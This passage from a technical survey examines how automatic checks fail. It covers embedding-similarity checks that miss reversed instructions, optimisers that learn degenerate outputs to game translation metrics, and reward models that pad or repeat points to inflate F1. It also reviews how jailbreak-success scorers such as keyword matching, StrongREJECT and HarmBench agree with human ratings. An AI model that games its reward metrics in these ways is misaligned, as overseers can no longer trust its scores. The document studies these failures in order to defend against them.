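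The main problem is that a writer can reverse the meaning of an English sentence by adding "not" or changing one word, leaving the rest unchanged, but has to replace most of the words to say the same thing afresh. "Lock the door at night" becomes its opposite with the addition of "do not". The two versions share five of their seven distinct words, which gives a Jaccard overlap of 0.71. "Secure the entrance after dark" gives roughly the same instruction as the original but has an overlap with it of only 0.11. In Frias's texts, naturally worded reversals had an average overlap of about 0.72 with the original, and full restatements about 0.06. Any score that mostly measures wording will therefore rate such reversals as closer to the original than the restatements.

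The audited check was used in a working system to raise an alarm if a rewritten instruction drifted from the original, which it judged by whether their cosine similarity fell below 0.60. Frias gave it 56 rewrites that changed the meaning, and it caught none. One changed "Withhold the study drug from any participant who reports chest tightness" to an instruction to administer the drug, and scored 0.9608. The lowest of the 56 scores was 0.832, far above the threshold.

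Raising the threshold would not have helped much, because the 15 faithful rewrites in the test scored between 0.869 and 0.993, in the same range as the broken ones. Even a threshold chosen using the test answers reached a balanced accuracy of only 0.573 on one set of texts and 0.550 on the other. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of faithful rewrites that a check accepts and the share of broken ones that it rejects, so a check that accepts everything scores 0.5.

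The cosine did worse when a rewrite weakened "must" to "should" or changed a quantity than it did on negation. In one set of texts, every rewrite that weakened an obligation scored higher than every faithful rewrite. The deployed check approved all 71 rewrites and never fired, so Frias's description of checks like this as firing backwards overstates what happened here.

### What the audit found with wording held constant

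These results alone don't show that embeddings fail to register reversals. The reversals kept the original wording and the restatements did not, so the encoders (the models that produce the embeddings) may have been responding only to that difference. Frias's solution was a 2×2 design. Each original instruction gets four variants, which either keep or reverse the decision and stay either close to or far from the original wording. For "Lock the door at night", the four could be:

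| | Close wording | Distant wording |
|---|---|---|
| Same decision | "Lock the door every night." | "Secure the entrance after dark." |
| Opposite decision | "Do not lock the door at night." | "Leave the entrance open after dark." |

The test set had 80 pairs, built from ten originals for each of two tasks. One task was to judge whether two hypotheses are really different, and the other was to judge whether a constraint survives a rewrite. Frias ran nine encoder configurations, built from seven models, and reported AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen pair with the same decision scores higher than a randomly chosen pair with opposite decisions. An AUROC of 1 means the score always ranks the pairs correctly, 0.5 is chance, and 0 means it always ranks them backwards.

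A tester who writes examples in the natural way compares only two of the four cells, reversals that stay close to the original wording and restatements that depart from it. On that comparison, the AUROC was exactly 0 in 13 of the 18 combinations of encoder and task, and never above 0.04. Frias had already made this mistake, and once treated it as a headline result that reversals moved the embedding less than restatements in all 180 cases. After Frias matched the wording, reversals moved the embedding more in 29 of 36 comparisons.

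With all four cells in use, all nine encoders distinguished close from distant wording almost perfectly (AUROC 0.975 to 1.000). On the decision itself, they ranged from 0.440 to 0.815, and the configuration from the deployed system was at chance. The top two encoders did quite well, reaching 0.79 to 0.90 across the two tasks, on the comparison that matters most to a rewriter, between a reversal and a paraphrase that both keep most of the original wording. The common claim that embeddings cannot represent negation is therefore too strong, and part of its support probably comes from tests with the same flaw as Frias's first one.

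A fixed threshold can perform poorly even when AUROC at matched wording is good. The best threshold for close-worded pairs differed from the best one for distant pairs by 0.11 to 0.56, and a check that uses only the cosine cannot distinguish the two kinds. Frias tried five thresholds from published software and guidance on every encoder and task, 90 combinations in all. Balanced accuracy never exceeded 0.700, and the median was 0.525.

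### Repairs that failed

Frias then wrote down predictions and pass marks for two repairs, tested them, and compared the results with an earlier result for a third. All three results come from the two sets of texts used to test the deployed check. Frias had used the first set during earlier work, and a separate session had written the second without access to the first.

| Repair | First set | Second set |
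|---|---|---|
| Switch to the encoder that did best in the audit | 0.485 | 0.433 |
| Combine the cosine with the word overlap | 0.750 | 0.533 |
| Use an entailment model instead (AUROC) | 0.831 | 0.533 |

Chance is 0.5 throughout. The encoder switch failed everywhere, as Frias had predicted, because faithful and broken rewrites in these texts still differed in how much wording they kept. Frias had expected the combination, which adjusts the verdict for how many words the texts share, to pass. It would have looked successful if tested only on the first set, but the link between wording and faithfulness changed with the writer. Faithful rewrites had overlaps with their originals of 0.11 to 0.50 in the first set and 0.06 to 0.79 in the second, so an adjustment that suited one set did not suit the other.

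An entailment model estimates whether one text must be true if another is, which seems closer to the question of whether they mean the same thing. Its result on the second set is too imprecise to justify dismissing the approach, because that set had only 10 faithful rewrites and the 95 per cent interval runs from 0.36 to 0.71.

The audit is small, with one author, one annotator, and ten pairs in each cell for each task. One language model generated the texts, which are mostly short software and clinical instructions. The "separate session" behind the second set was the same operator's model working in isolation, not another person. The favourable figures need the most caution. Frias picked out the top two of nine configurations on ten pairs of each kind, so luck probably raised their scores, and the interval for the best one runs from 0.73 to 1.00. The result for the deployed check is more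 reliable, because none of the 56 scores came close to the threshold, but it covers only one system.

### Larger tests with controlled edits

In *Sentence Smith*, Li, Michail and colleagues (2025) tested 29 encoders on about 13,000 examples, each containing a sentence, a paraphrase of it and an edited version with a different meaning. An encoder fails if it scores the edited version as at least as similar to the original as the paraphrase is. To make the edited versions, a program converts a sentence into a graph of who does what to whom, changes the graph by a fixed rule, and generates a new sentence from it. For instance, swapping two roles turns "The snake bites the tiger" into "The tiger bites the snake".

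| Edit | Failures, all encoders |
|---|---|
| Replace a word with its opposite | 31.0% |
| Negate part of the sentence | 29.2% |
| Swap two roles | 20.8% |
| Delete a detail | 10.3% |
| Replace a word with a broader one | 8.7% |

Two people checked 200 of the edits and agreed that at least 98 per cent had changed the meaning. The low rates for deletions and broader words may understate the problem in real rewrites, because Li and colleagues kept only edits that an entailment model had confidently marked as contradictions. Most deletions in a real rewrite leave something out without contradicting the original.

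The failure rate of about 30 per cent on negation is far lower than the near-total failure in Frias's naive test, largely because the paraphrases differ. Li and colleagues used two collections, one whose paraphrases keep most of the original words (a word-overlap similarity of 0.9) and one whose paraphrases reword more freely (0.4). On a combined measure of ranking accuracy, LaBSE, a multilingual encoder, scored 0.97 with the first collection and 0.54 with the second. The score of the best of the 29 encoders fell from 0.95 to 0.80. Encoders' performance on general embedding benchmarks correlated only moderately with their performance on this one (a rank correlation of 0.54).

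A 2023 study by Anschütz and colleagues, cited by Frias, found that evaluation metrics learned from BERT-like models were also insensitive to negation. The problem may be worse in longer passages, where a single changed word makes up less of the text. In *Text Corpora as Concept Fields*, Kersting, Castelli and colleagues (2026) had a language model rewrite pairs of sentences from US federal regulations, some faithfully and some with a changed meaning. They used cosine to compare each rewrite with the closest passage in the regulations, leaving the less clear half of the cases undecided. Among the rest, the cosine comparison wrongly flagged only 6 faithful rewrites out of more than 10,000, but missed a quarter of the changed ones. They link the misses to the difficulty of capturing negation inside a larger context.

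### Training encoders on negation

An encoder might fail on negation because its embedding leaves out the word "not", or because the cosine gives the word too little weight. Two studies of encoders that match text with other media point towards the second explanation. *Similarity Is Not Logic* (2026) found that putting "not" before a concept shifted the text embedding by 31 per cent of its length in the image encoders it examined. The shift was in a fairly consistent direction, so the embedding did contain the negation. *The Sound of Absence* (2026) found that negating a sound moved one audio model's embedding only 12 per cent as far as naming a different sound did. It also found that the embeddings preserved which sounds a text mentioned better than which of them it negated. Reweighting the cosine could not recover that distinction.

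Cao's repair assumes that the encoder's output already contains the information needed to separate negations from paraphrases. It leaves the encoder unchanged and gives more weight to the positions in the list of numbers that best separate the two. When the choice was between a paraphrase and a plain negation, this raised average accuracy from 77 to 82 per cent, and agreement with human similarity ratings fell by only about one point. In a harder test with three candidates that mixed negations with opposites, weights learned from 200 examples of the same kind raised accuracy from 59 to 74 per cent, but weights learned from plain negations added only about two points. The method seems to need examples of each kind of error it is meant to catch.

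Others retrain the encoder. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (Truong, Verspoor and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-3.5 to write negated and hedged versions of 31,000 sentences, then trained an encoder to place a sentence near its hedged versions ("I will probably go to school") and far from its negated ones ("I will not go to school"). Before training, the encoder gave "Global warming is real" a cosine similarity of 0.81 with "Global warming is a hoax" and 0.78 with "There is no doubt that global warming is real". After training, the figures were 0.39 and 0.85. The average score on four negation tests rose from 32 to 54.

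Truong and colleagues describe performance on general benchmarks as competitive, and the overall average fell only slightly, from 58.8 to 57.1. The score for retrieval, finding documents relevant to a query, fell much further, from 43.1 to 35.8. Their treatment of hedging also creates a problem for faithfulness checks, because an encoder that has learned to place hedged sentences near the original will probably be no better at catching a "must" that has become a "should", and may well be worse. This was already among the errors that cosine similarity handled worst in Frias's audit.

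In *Training for Compositional Sensitivity Reduces Dense Retrieval Generalization*, Ralev, Baral and colleagues (2026) trained two versions of each of four encoders, one on ordinary search data and one with added near-misses, such as negated sentences and sentences with swapped roles. They tested both versions on search collections that neither had trained on. Adding near-misses lowered the ranking score by 8 to 9 per cent in three encoders and by 40 per cent in the fourth. The encoders became better at separating negations from genuine matches, but still did not clearly separate role swaps. Both versions trained for the same length of time, so the version with near-misses spent less time on ordinary search data, which may explain some of the loss.

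Ralev and colleagues think the conflict is built into the method. An encoder for search must place a sentence near other texts about the same things, and the easiest way is to make its embedding roughly the sum of the embeddings of its parts. But a sum does not depend on order, so "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" get nearly the same embedding. Separating them uses embedding space that the encoder needs to group texts by topic. The argument extends a mathematical result about image encoders under idealised conditions, and the experiment supports the argument but does not prove it.

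They propose a separate check that uses the full grid of cosines between the tokens of one text and the tokens of the other. Keeping only each token's best match, as BERTScore does, worked well for ranking search results but gave near-misses almost the same scores as identical texts. A small neural network trained on the whole grid separated the two much better. The loss in retrieval also matters less for rewriting than for search, because a developer can use one encoder to check rewrites and another to search.

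## Optimising text against a similarity metric

A tester can only include errors they think of, such as a missing "not" or two swapped roles, but an optimiser keeps any text that scores well, including text no tester would think of.

Some of the text that optimisation finds is degenerate, meaning that it scores well despite being repetitive or unrelated to the source. In meaning drift, the rewrite still deals with its source but says or asks something different that the task did not call for. "How do I stop a Python process from being killed?" is a case of meaning drift. A remark about the weather, or the word "process" repeated forty times, would be degenerate text if a metric rated it highly as a rewrite of the Python question. Readers will usually notice degenerate text after a few outputs in a row, but to find drift they have to compare each rewrite with its source.

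### Universal translations

The clearest case of degenerate text comes from machine translation. In *BLEURT Has Universal Translations*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023) trained translation models to raise their scores on one automatic metric at a time, then examined their output.

Their method, minimum risk training, has two stages. The model first learns in the usual way from pairs of source sentences and human translations, which makes the human translations more probable. In the second stage, the model writes twelve candidate translations of each source sentence, and the metric compares each candidate with the human translation. Training then reduces the risk, which is the loss averaged over the candidates and weighted by the probability that the model gives each one:

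risk = Σ P(c | x) · Δ(c, ref)

Here c is a candidate, ref is the human translation, and the loss Δ is larger when the metric's score is lower. Suppose a sentence has two candidates, the first with probability 0.7 and a metric score of 0.6, and the second with probability 0.3 and a score of 0.9. The expected score is 0.69. Making the candidates equally probable raises it to 0.75, so training shifts probability towards the second.

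The group tested BLEU, BERTScore, BLEURT, COMET, UniTE and BARTScore. Like BLEURT and COMET, UniTE was trained on human ratings. It can compare a translation with the reference alone or with both the reference and the source. BARTScore rates a translation by the probability that the language model BART assigns to it, given the source or the reference. The table shows how far three scores had moved by the time the optimised metric peaked in English-to-German translation. A fall of more than 100 per cent means that the score went from positive to negative.

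| Metric optimised | Change in that metric | Change in BLEU | Change in COMET |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| BERTScore | +0.7% | +0.7% | +4.6% |
| COMET | +13.4% | −14.8% | +13.4% |
| UniTE, reference only | +19.1% | −31.7% | +2.7% |
| UniTE, source and reference | +21.7% | −39.1% | −4.3% |
| BLEURT | +15.0% | −100% | −435% |
| BARTScore | +92.2% | −100% | −574% |

Optimising a translation model for BLEURT raised its BLEURT score by 15 per cent, but its BLEU score fell to zero because the model had largely stopped translating. For 1,075 of the 3,003 test sentences, it wrote one of two versions of the same German hotel review, which differ only in one capital letter. The review praises the location and the staff and contains a non-existent word, "hilfehilfsbereit" (roughly "help-helpful"). It scored 0.87 on BLEURT when the reference was "123", 0.90 when it was "a", and 0.83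 when it was a sentence wishing the reader sunshine. Yan and colleagues call such texts universal translations because they score well whatever the reference is. In a rewriting system, where the source takes the place of the reference, a text like this would presumably pass the similarity check for almost any source.

When the group optimised German-to-English translation for BARTScore, the most common outputs were cruder, consisting of "Mallorca!" repeated over and over. In another version of the experiment, which scored how probable the reference was given the translation, the model produced a suffix that could follow even a correct translation without lowering the score.

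Whether optimising for BLEURT lowered the other metrics depended on the direction of translation. For translation into English, BLEURT peaked after 100 to 550 training steps, and COMET and UniTE rose with it. For translation out of English, BLEURT kept rising for 1,400 to 5,750 steps while the other metrics fell sharply. Optimising for BARTScore lowered the other metrics in all six directions.

Counting repeated outputs would have revealed the hotel reviews. Yan and colleagues measured the variety of the German outputs by their entropy, which for 3,003 texts is at most 11.55 bits, when all the texts differ. The human translations reached this maximum, but the outputs of the model trained on BLEURT reached only 6.58 bits, the same as about 96 sentences used equally often. This check needs no references or judges, but it would miss meaning drift, because rewrites that have drifted can still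 differ from one another.

#### Why these texts score well

Yan and colleagues attribute BLEURT's fault to skewed training data. The translation model learned from English-German sentences that included many near-identical hotel reviews ("The room was clean and comfortable"), so it could easily produce another one. The group suggests that BLEURT tolerates such reviews because its training included artificial examples derived from similar translation data. Their account of the translation model fits the evidence well, but the claim about BLEURT is a conjecture, since they did not train a version of BLEURT without the reviews to see whether the fault disappeared.

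For BARTScore, they blame the type of metric. A score based on a language model's probabilities tends to favour text that is easy to generate, such as repeated simple words. More varied training data might therefore do little to help.

The metrics that stayed stable are harder to assess. Optimising BLEU changed nothing, but Yan and colleagues had already used BLEU to select the starting model, so little was left to gain. BERTScore stopped improving after a few steps. COMET and UniTE improved substantially without any collapse, but optimising them lowered BLEU in every translation direction. Yan and colleagues think the models may have moved towards translations with the right meaning but different words. That is plausible, since BLEU penalises rewording, but some of the fall could also come from changes in meaning. Nobody rated the translations, so it is unclear how much each contributed.

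#### Two remedies

The first remedy keeps the original training objective in the mix:

loss = λ · L_risk + (1 − λ) · L_likelihood

L_risk is the risk that the metric defines, and L_likelihood is lower when the model gives the human translation a higher probability, word by word. At λ = 0.4 or 0.6, optimising English-to-German translation for BLEURT no longer lowered scores on the other metrics, and scores on those trained on human ratings rose. Stopping the unmodified training before it collapsed gave larger gains in BLEURT, COMET and UniTE, but lowered BLEU and BERTScore. The likelihood term also requires a human-written target for every source text, and developers of rewriters rarely have these.

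The second remedy optimises two metrics together. Adding BERTScore to BLEURT removed the hotel reviews and raised COMET and UniTE scores. Adding COMET instead of BERTScore raised both scores by about 14.5 per cent, and the outputs were again as varied as the human translations.

Both remedies clearly prevented the collapse, but it is less clear that they improved the translations, because Yan and colleagues judged the translations only by automatic metrics. COMET and UniTE are built on the same language model and tended to rise and fall together, so their agreement is weak evidence of improvement. The researchers acknowledge that their method cannot reveal a flaw that all the metrics share.

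### Second-order adversarial examples

When researchers reword a text to test a classifier, they count a changed label as the classifier's mistake if a similarity metric still scores the two texts above some threshold. But Morris (2020) pointed out in *Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples* that the mistake may be in the metric's score instead.

One of Morris's examples involves a model that predicts whether one sentence follows from another. The model correctly labelled "Two men are sitting down" as following from "Two bearded men sit side by side". When a program changed the second sentence to "Two women are standing down", the model correctly labelled it a contradiction. But the Universal Sentence Encoder, a widely used embedding model from 2018, gave the two versions of the second sentence a cosine similarity of 0.93. A standard test would have counted the model's correct change of label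 as an error.

Morris calls a rewording a first-order adversarial example if it keeps the meaning but changes the classifier's label. A rewording is a second-order example if it changes the meaning and the similarity metric fails to detect the change, regardless of the classifier's output. Both kinds give a rewriter a high pass score and high similarity, so a developer cannot tell from the combined score which kind the optimiser has found.

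To test how often metrics fail in this way, Morris used a program that replaced at least three words in a text with their opposites. An attempt succeeded if the new text's similarity to the original stayed above the threshold. In one film review, "please" became "displease", "love" became "hate" and "young" became "old", and the similarity was still 0.92. Another search replaced words with synonyms and succeeded if a classifier changed its label while the similarity stayed above the threshold.

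Metrics use different scales, so Morris varied the threshold and plotted the success rates of the two searches against each other. The robustness score is the area under this curve divided by the product of the two highest success rates, and it ranges from 0 to 1. If the highest rates are 0.7 and 0.3 and the area is 0.105, the score is 0.105/0.21, or 0.5. A good metric accepts many synonym texts before it accepts many antonym texts, while one that accepts all the antonym texts at the same threshold scores 0.

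Across three datasets, with three classifiers for each, the Universal Sentence Encoder scored between 0.38 and 0.73, and BERTScore between 0.29 and 0.59. The encoder scored higher in all nine cases, though once by only 0.001. Morris concludes that BERTScore is nearly ineffective as a check on such rewordings. This seems too strong for scores so far above 0, but the result is surprising because BERTScore had agreed better with human judgements of translations.

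The searches found first-order examples more than twice as often as second-order ones. Morris infers that most of the failures reported in earlier work were probably real failures of the classifiers, and cites human studies in which about 65 per cent of such rewordings kept their meaning.

The antonym search had to change at least three words, while the synonym search could stop after one, so second-order examples may be rarer partly because Morris made them harder to find. Antonyms can also cancel out ("few people failed" means much the same as "many people passed"), in which case a high similarity score is correct. The 100 texts from each dataset are better evidence that second-order examples exist than of how common they are.

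### Padding

Some metrics reward a text for covering everything in the reference but penalise additions little or not at all, so an optimiser can raise the score by writing more. chrF has a mild form of this weakness because its usual settings give recall more weight than precision. If a rewrite contains all of the source's character n-grams and an equal number that do not match, its recall is 1 and its precision is 0.5. chrF gives this rewrite 0.83, compared with 0.67 if recall and precision had equal weight.

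In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models to compare two responses, write a critique and name the better one. To encourage sound critiques as well as correct choices, they rewarded a model when its critique resembled one written by a person. They first measured this resemblance by recall, the share of the person's points that the model also made. The model learned to write too many points, and its training reward rose while its results on separate benchmarks fell.

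The group then switched to F1, which combines recall with precision (the share of the model's points that match the person's). Suppose the person made two points. A critique that lists ten points, including both of those, has a recall of 1 but a precision of 0.2, for an F1 of 0.33. A critique that makes only one of the two points gets 0.67. F1 removes the reward for padding with new points, but in longer training runs the model began repeating identical ones. If the scorer counts every copy, repetition can raise precision. In the same example, one correct point and one wrong one give an F1 of 0.5, while four copies of the correct point and one wrong one give 0.62. The group finally instructed the scorer, also a language model, to check for repetition first.

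They describe these episodes as practical observations and give no figures for them. In an earlier comparison in the same work, they labelled 49 critiques as correct or not and tested how well different measures reproduced the labels. With GPT-5-mini as the scorer, and counting only the main points, recall and F1 each matched the label in 42 of the 49 cases. This test therefore did not reveal that a model could exploit recall much more easily than F1.

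*AffectGPT-RL* (Lian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to name the emotions of people in videos, using a metric with a similar loophole. Because there is no fixed list of emotions, the metric first groups words with similar meanings, such as "happy" and "joyful", and then computes F1 over the groups. This avoids penalising the model for choosing a different synonym from the human annotator, but it also means that adding a second word from the same group does not lower precision. Each extra word still has some chance of landing in another correct group, so the model wrote long lists of emotion words.

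Lian and colleagues multiplied the reward by a penalty whenever the model listed more words than the annotator, and they tried three versions of the penalty. If the model listed six words and the annotator three, the strictest version would cut the reward to a quarter, the middle one to half and the mildest to about 61 per cent. All three stopped the overlong lists. The score was 68.39 without a penalty and between 67.60 and 68.05 with one. Extra words can inflate this score, so the small drop need not mean that the model became worse at recognising emotions. The reward deteriorated during training with the strictest version, so the group preferred the other two.

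### Metric interference in translation

Many translation systems leave the model unchanged and use a metric to choose among its candidates, as in best-of-n selection. One common method, minimum Bayes risk decoding, scores each candidate by its average similarity to all the candidates and chooses the one with the highest average:

score(c_i) = (1/n) · Σ_j sim(c_i, c_j)

The method compares each candidate translation with the other candidates instead of a human reference, on the assumption that a translation resembling many others is probably right. A related method uses a metric that compares each candidate with the source text, so it needs no reference.

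Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag (2024), in *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, had Gemini 1.0 Pro, now an old model, write 128 candidate translations of each source text in 14 language pairs. They used various metrics to choose among the candidates and compared the results with the model's ordinary output. Choosing with MetricX, a neural metric from Google on which lower scores are better, improved the average MetricX score from 1.58 to 0.66. The score on XCOMET-XXL, another neural metric, which was not used in the choice, rose from 82.3 to 85.5, but BLEU fell from 26.4 to 18.1.

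Human raters then marked errors in translations of 400 passages for each of six language pairs. Translations chosen using any single metric were not generally better than the ordinary output. In four combinations of metric and language pair, the raters found the chosen translations significantly worse, though they scored significantly better on other neural metrics. Translations chosen by average rank across several metrics were better than the ordinary output.

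The results conflict with earlier studies, in which people preferred translations chosen by a single metric. Kovacs and colleagues suggest that those gains came from fluency and style, which have since become routine for language models. Their raters rated even the ordinary output above the professional reference translations. Choosing with a single metric still tended to improve fluency in widely spoken languages, but it lowered accuracy in most language pairs. The loss of accuracy matters more now because fluency has less room to improve.

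In one example, the Chinese source answers a question about whether an order has been sent, saying that the seller has not sent it yet but can do so in the afternoon. MetricX and XCOMET-XXL both selected a translation that says the seller does not have the item in stock. XCOMET-XXL gave it 1.000, the maximum score, while the human rater penalised it heavily for accuracy. The translation is fluent and still about the order, but its meaning has drifted. Kovacs and colleagues suspect that the method encourages such errors because a reference-based metric like MetricX compares the candidates only with each other, so a mistake that many candidates share raises a translation's score.

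The study used one translation model and one rater for each translation, so small differences between systems are uncertain. But Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern with different models in *Adding Chocolate to MINT*. They call the problem metric interference, which occurs when developers use the same metric, or a related one, both to tune a system and to evaluate it. When they used COMET to choose among 20 translations from English to Chinese, COMET rose from 87.2 to 88.4, but BLEU fell from 44.5 to 40.2 and BLEURT from 72.9 to 72.6.

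Among sentences whose chrF score did not change, selecting translations with COMET still raised the COMET score by almost 2 points on average. When two ordinary systems differ by that much, people prefer the higher-scoring one about 95 per cent of the time. Selecting with BLEURT also inflated COMET scores, though less. Neural metrics share much of their training data and design, so evaluating with a second one may repeat the first one's mistakes.

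A public competition in 2024 showed the effect on a larger scale. A version of the translation model Tower-v2 that used COMET to choose its output ranked first in all 11 language pairs by automatic metrics, but not by human evaluation. In the group's experiments, language models used as judges had the same weakness. Using the judge model Prometheus 2 to choose Chinese-to-English translations raised the average rating it gave them from 3.54 to 4.06, but lowered their COMET and chrF scores.

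Interference was much less harmful when the metric was used only to select training data. Pombal and colleagues trained copies of a small model on 80,000 sentence pairs that different metrics had picked from a pool of 10 million. Each metric tended to give higher scores to the model trained on its own selection, but most metrics, including BLEU and chrF, scored the models trained on selected data above one trained on a random sample. Selecting data with metrics therefore produced a real improvement, and the metrics were unreliable mainly for ranking the selections.

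### How far the metrics have improved

Metrics trained on human ratings agree with people better than metrics that count shared words or characters, but the advantage varies a great deal. Kovacs and colleagues measured how well metrics agreed with their raters using Kendall's tau, the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. For Chinese to English, the neural metric XCOMET-XL scored 0.34, so ignoring ties, it ordered about two-thirds of pairs as the raters did. chrF, which counts shared character sequences, scored 0.04. For English to German, XCOMET-XL scored 0.13, equivalent to ordering about 56 per cent of pairs as the raters did, and chrF again scored 0.04. Many of these translations had already been selected using metrics, which may have lowered the agreement.

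Whole systems are easier to rank than sentences. Pombal and colleagues used a measure that equals 1 when a metric ranks systems as people do, with the same confidence. On comparisons involving the competition version of Tower-v2, chrF scored 0.60 and three neural metrics scored 0.82 to 0.83. When they compared Tower-v2 only with the strongest systems, the neural metrics fell to 0.65 to 0.68. COMET did as well as the other two neural metrics even though Tower-v2 was optimised for it, so switching metrics would not have helped.

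Their proposed correction, MintAdjust, first learns how COMET's scores relate to those of other metrics on translations that no metric has chosen. It then uses the other metrics to estimate what the optimised system's COMET score would have been without interference. This raised agreement with people from 0.8277 to 0.8278 across all systems, and from 0.678 to 0.685 among the strongest. Other mixes of metrics worked better, reaching up to 0.866, but the group compared them on the same test data, so that figure is probably optimistic.

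The errors the newer metrics miss look much less absurd than the hotel review, but the experiments also gave the metrics fewer chances to reward nonsense. Kovacs and colleagues and Pombal and colleagues used the metrics to choose among translations that a competent model had already written. Yan and colleagues trained the model itself, until a text it would hardly ever have produced became its most common output. Their result for COMET and UniTE remains the best evidence that a neural metric can withstand such training, though the scores for those two metrics peaked after at most 800 steps, compared with 5,750 steps for BLEURT in its worst run.

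## Refusal scorers and safety classifiers

Pass scores can be as misleading as similarity metrics. A developer who has the Python question rewritten wants the cautious model to explain how to end the process, but a refusal scorer may only check the response for a stock apology.

### What a pass can mean

A pass can support four claims: that the response contains no refusal phrase, that the model did not decline, that it answered the request as the user first meant it, and that the answer is correct and useful. The table applies these claims to five possible responses to "How do I kill a Python process that will not stop?"

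| Response | No refusal phrase | Did not decline | Answered the request | Correct and useful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Harming others is never the solution." | yes | no | no | no |
| "A Python process is a running copy of the Python interpreter." | yes | yes | no | no |
| "Press Ctrl+S in the terminal." | yes | yes | yes | no |
| "On Linux, find its process ID and run kill -9 with that number." | yes | yes | yes | yes |
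| "I can't tell which system you use, but on Windows you can end it in Task Manager." | no | yes | yes | yes |

The third response is wrong because Ctrl+S usually only pauses the terminal's output. The last three claims build on one another, since a correct answer must be an answer and an answer is not a refusal. The first claim is independent of these, because a model can refuse without using a stock phrase and a good answer can contain "I can't".

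To test the third claim, a scorer has to compare the response with the source, not with the rewrite. If a rewriter turns the question into "How do I stop a Python process from being killed?", the model may answer that question correctly. A scorer that receives only the rewrite and the response will then pass the response, even though the user wanted to stop the process.

### Keywords, classifiers and rubrics

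Keyword matching needs the least computation of any kind of refusal scorer. It searches the response for listed phrases, such as "I cannot", and counts any response that contains none of them as a non-refusal. Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, notes that early studies often checked only how the response began. Keyword matching always gives the same result on the same text, so other researchers can reproduce the results exactly, but it tests only the first claim.

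Small typographic differences can change a keyword filter's results. Kashif, Sadek and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Is Not Scored*, filtered refusals out of two sets of 360 responses by searching for "I cannot", "I can't" and "I'm not able", and by removing very short responses. In one set, the filter at first missed 20 of 91 refusals because the model wrote "can't" with a curly apostrophe and the search pattern used a straight one. In the other set, 4 of the 67 responses it removed were not refusals. An optimiser rewarded by the uncorrected filter could have raised its pass rate just by getting the model to use more curly apostrophes.

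Trained classifiers learn from labelled examples instead of a list, and they can be trained for different tasks. Some researchers have reused toxicity or moderation classifiers to decide whether a model complied with a harmful request, but Mu points out that a response can contain toxic language without answering the request, and a harmful answer can be neutral in tone. Other classifiers also receive the request. The classifier in HarmBench, a safety benchmark, is a 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 that takes a description of a behaviour and a response, and predicts whether the response is an instance of it.

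A rubric judge is a language model that scores a response against written criteria. The best-known rubric comes from StrongREJECT, a benchmark that Souly, Lu and colleagues introduced in *A STRONGREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024). A jailbreak is a prompt designed to make a model answer a request that it would otherwise refuse, and the group wanted to know how often the answers were of any use. Their judge first reasons about the response in writing. It then decides whether the response is a refusal, and rates how specific and how convincing it is. The score is

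score = (1 − r) · (s + c − 2) / 8

where r is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, and s and c are the ratings for specificity and convincingness, each from 1 to 5. The two ratings add up to between 2 and 10, so subtracting 2 and dividing by 8 puts the score on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose the judge gives the Linux answer in the table 4 for specificity and 5 for convincingness. Its score is (4 + 5 − 2)/8, or about 0.88. A refusal scores 0 whatever its ratings, and so does a response that is not a refusal but has the lowest rating on both counts.

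The rescaling is easy to overlook, but without it, a plain average of the raw ratings would give the emptiest possible non-refusal a 1, the top of the intended scale. The formula also allows a high rating to offset a low one. With a pass mark just above 0.5, a very specific response (5) passes even if it is not very convincing (2).

This rubric tests the second claim directly and much of the third, but only partly tests the fourth, because an answer can be specific and convincing but still wrong. For example, a judge that does not know what Ctrl+S does might well give the third response in the table a high score.

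### How well the scorers agree with people

Souly and colleagues compared several scorers with human ratings. They used 17 jailbreaks to get responses from four models, including one with no safety training so that some responses would be useful. Five people rated each of 1,361 responses, and the researchers rescaled the median to run from 0 to 1. The table gives results for four of the scorers. Its last column compares how each scorer and the human raters ranked the jailbreaks on GPT-3.5 Turbo, where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse.

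| Scorer | Average score minus human score | Average size of error | Size of error where people scored above 0 | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword matching | +0.484 | 0.580 | 0.372 | −0.394 |
| OpenAI's moderation service | −0.161 | 0.197 | 0.761 | −0.103 |
| HarmBench classifier | +0.013 | 0.090 | 0.239 | 0.819 |
| StrongREJECT rubric | +0.012 | 0.077 | 0.196 | 0.846 |

Keyword matching overrated the responses by almost half the scale. Together with other averages from the same study, these figures imply that people gave about three-quarters of the responses the lowest rating, and that keyword matching passed roughly 65 per cent of those. Its ranking of the jailbreaks was also partly backwards, so a researcher who used it to choose the most effective jailbreak would have tended to pick one that people rated poorly.

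The moderation service looks moderately accurate overall, but mainly because it flagged very little and most responses were useless. On responses with some useful content, its average error was 0.761, the largest of all the scorers tested. This is expected from Mu's argument, since a moderation service classifies text by whether it is harmful, not by whether it answers a request.

Souly and colleagues tested their own rubric, using models that are now old. Mu's more recent comparison covers six scorers, none of them Mu's own, on two existing sets of human-labelled responses. Five of the scorers need a general language model as a judge, and Mu gave them all the same one so that differences would come from their procedures. The sixth was the HarmBench classifier.

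The first set has 400 responses, including refusals. JADES splits a request into weighted sub-questions and scores the answer to each. For the Python question, the sub-questions might be how to find the process and how to end it. JADES agreed with the human labels on 92.3 per cent of the responses, StrongREJECT on 89.5 per cent and HarmBench on 88.3 per cent. JailbreakBench's judge, which gives a single overall verdict, had the lowest F1 of the six, at 81.2 per cent.

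The second set is harder because it contains no refusals. People labelled 73 of its 330 responses as successes, so a scorer that marked every response as a failure would be right 78 per cent of the time. JailbreakBench's accuracy of 85.5 per cent is unimpressive by comparison. Its precision was only 64.7 per cent, so about a third of the responses it marked as successes were actually failures.

The false-pass rate, the share of failed responses that a scorer wrongly passes, matters most when an optimiser is searching for passes. On the second set, it was 3.9 per cent for JADES. Mu's other figures imply about 6 per cent for StrongREJECT and 12 per cent for JailbreakBench. All three rates are higher than the 2 per cent in the earlier invented example, where fifty tries produced at least one false pass more often than not. The responses had not been selected using these scorers, so the rates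 could be worse after optimisation.

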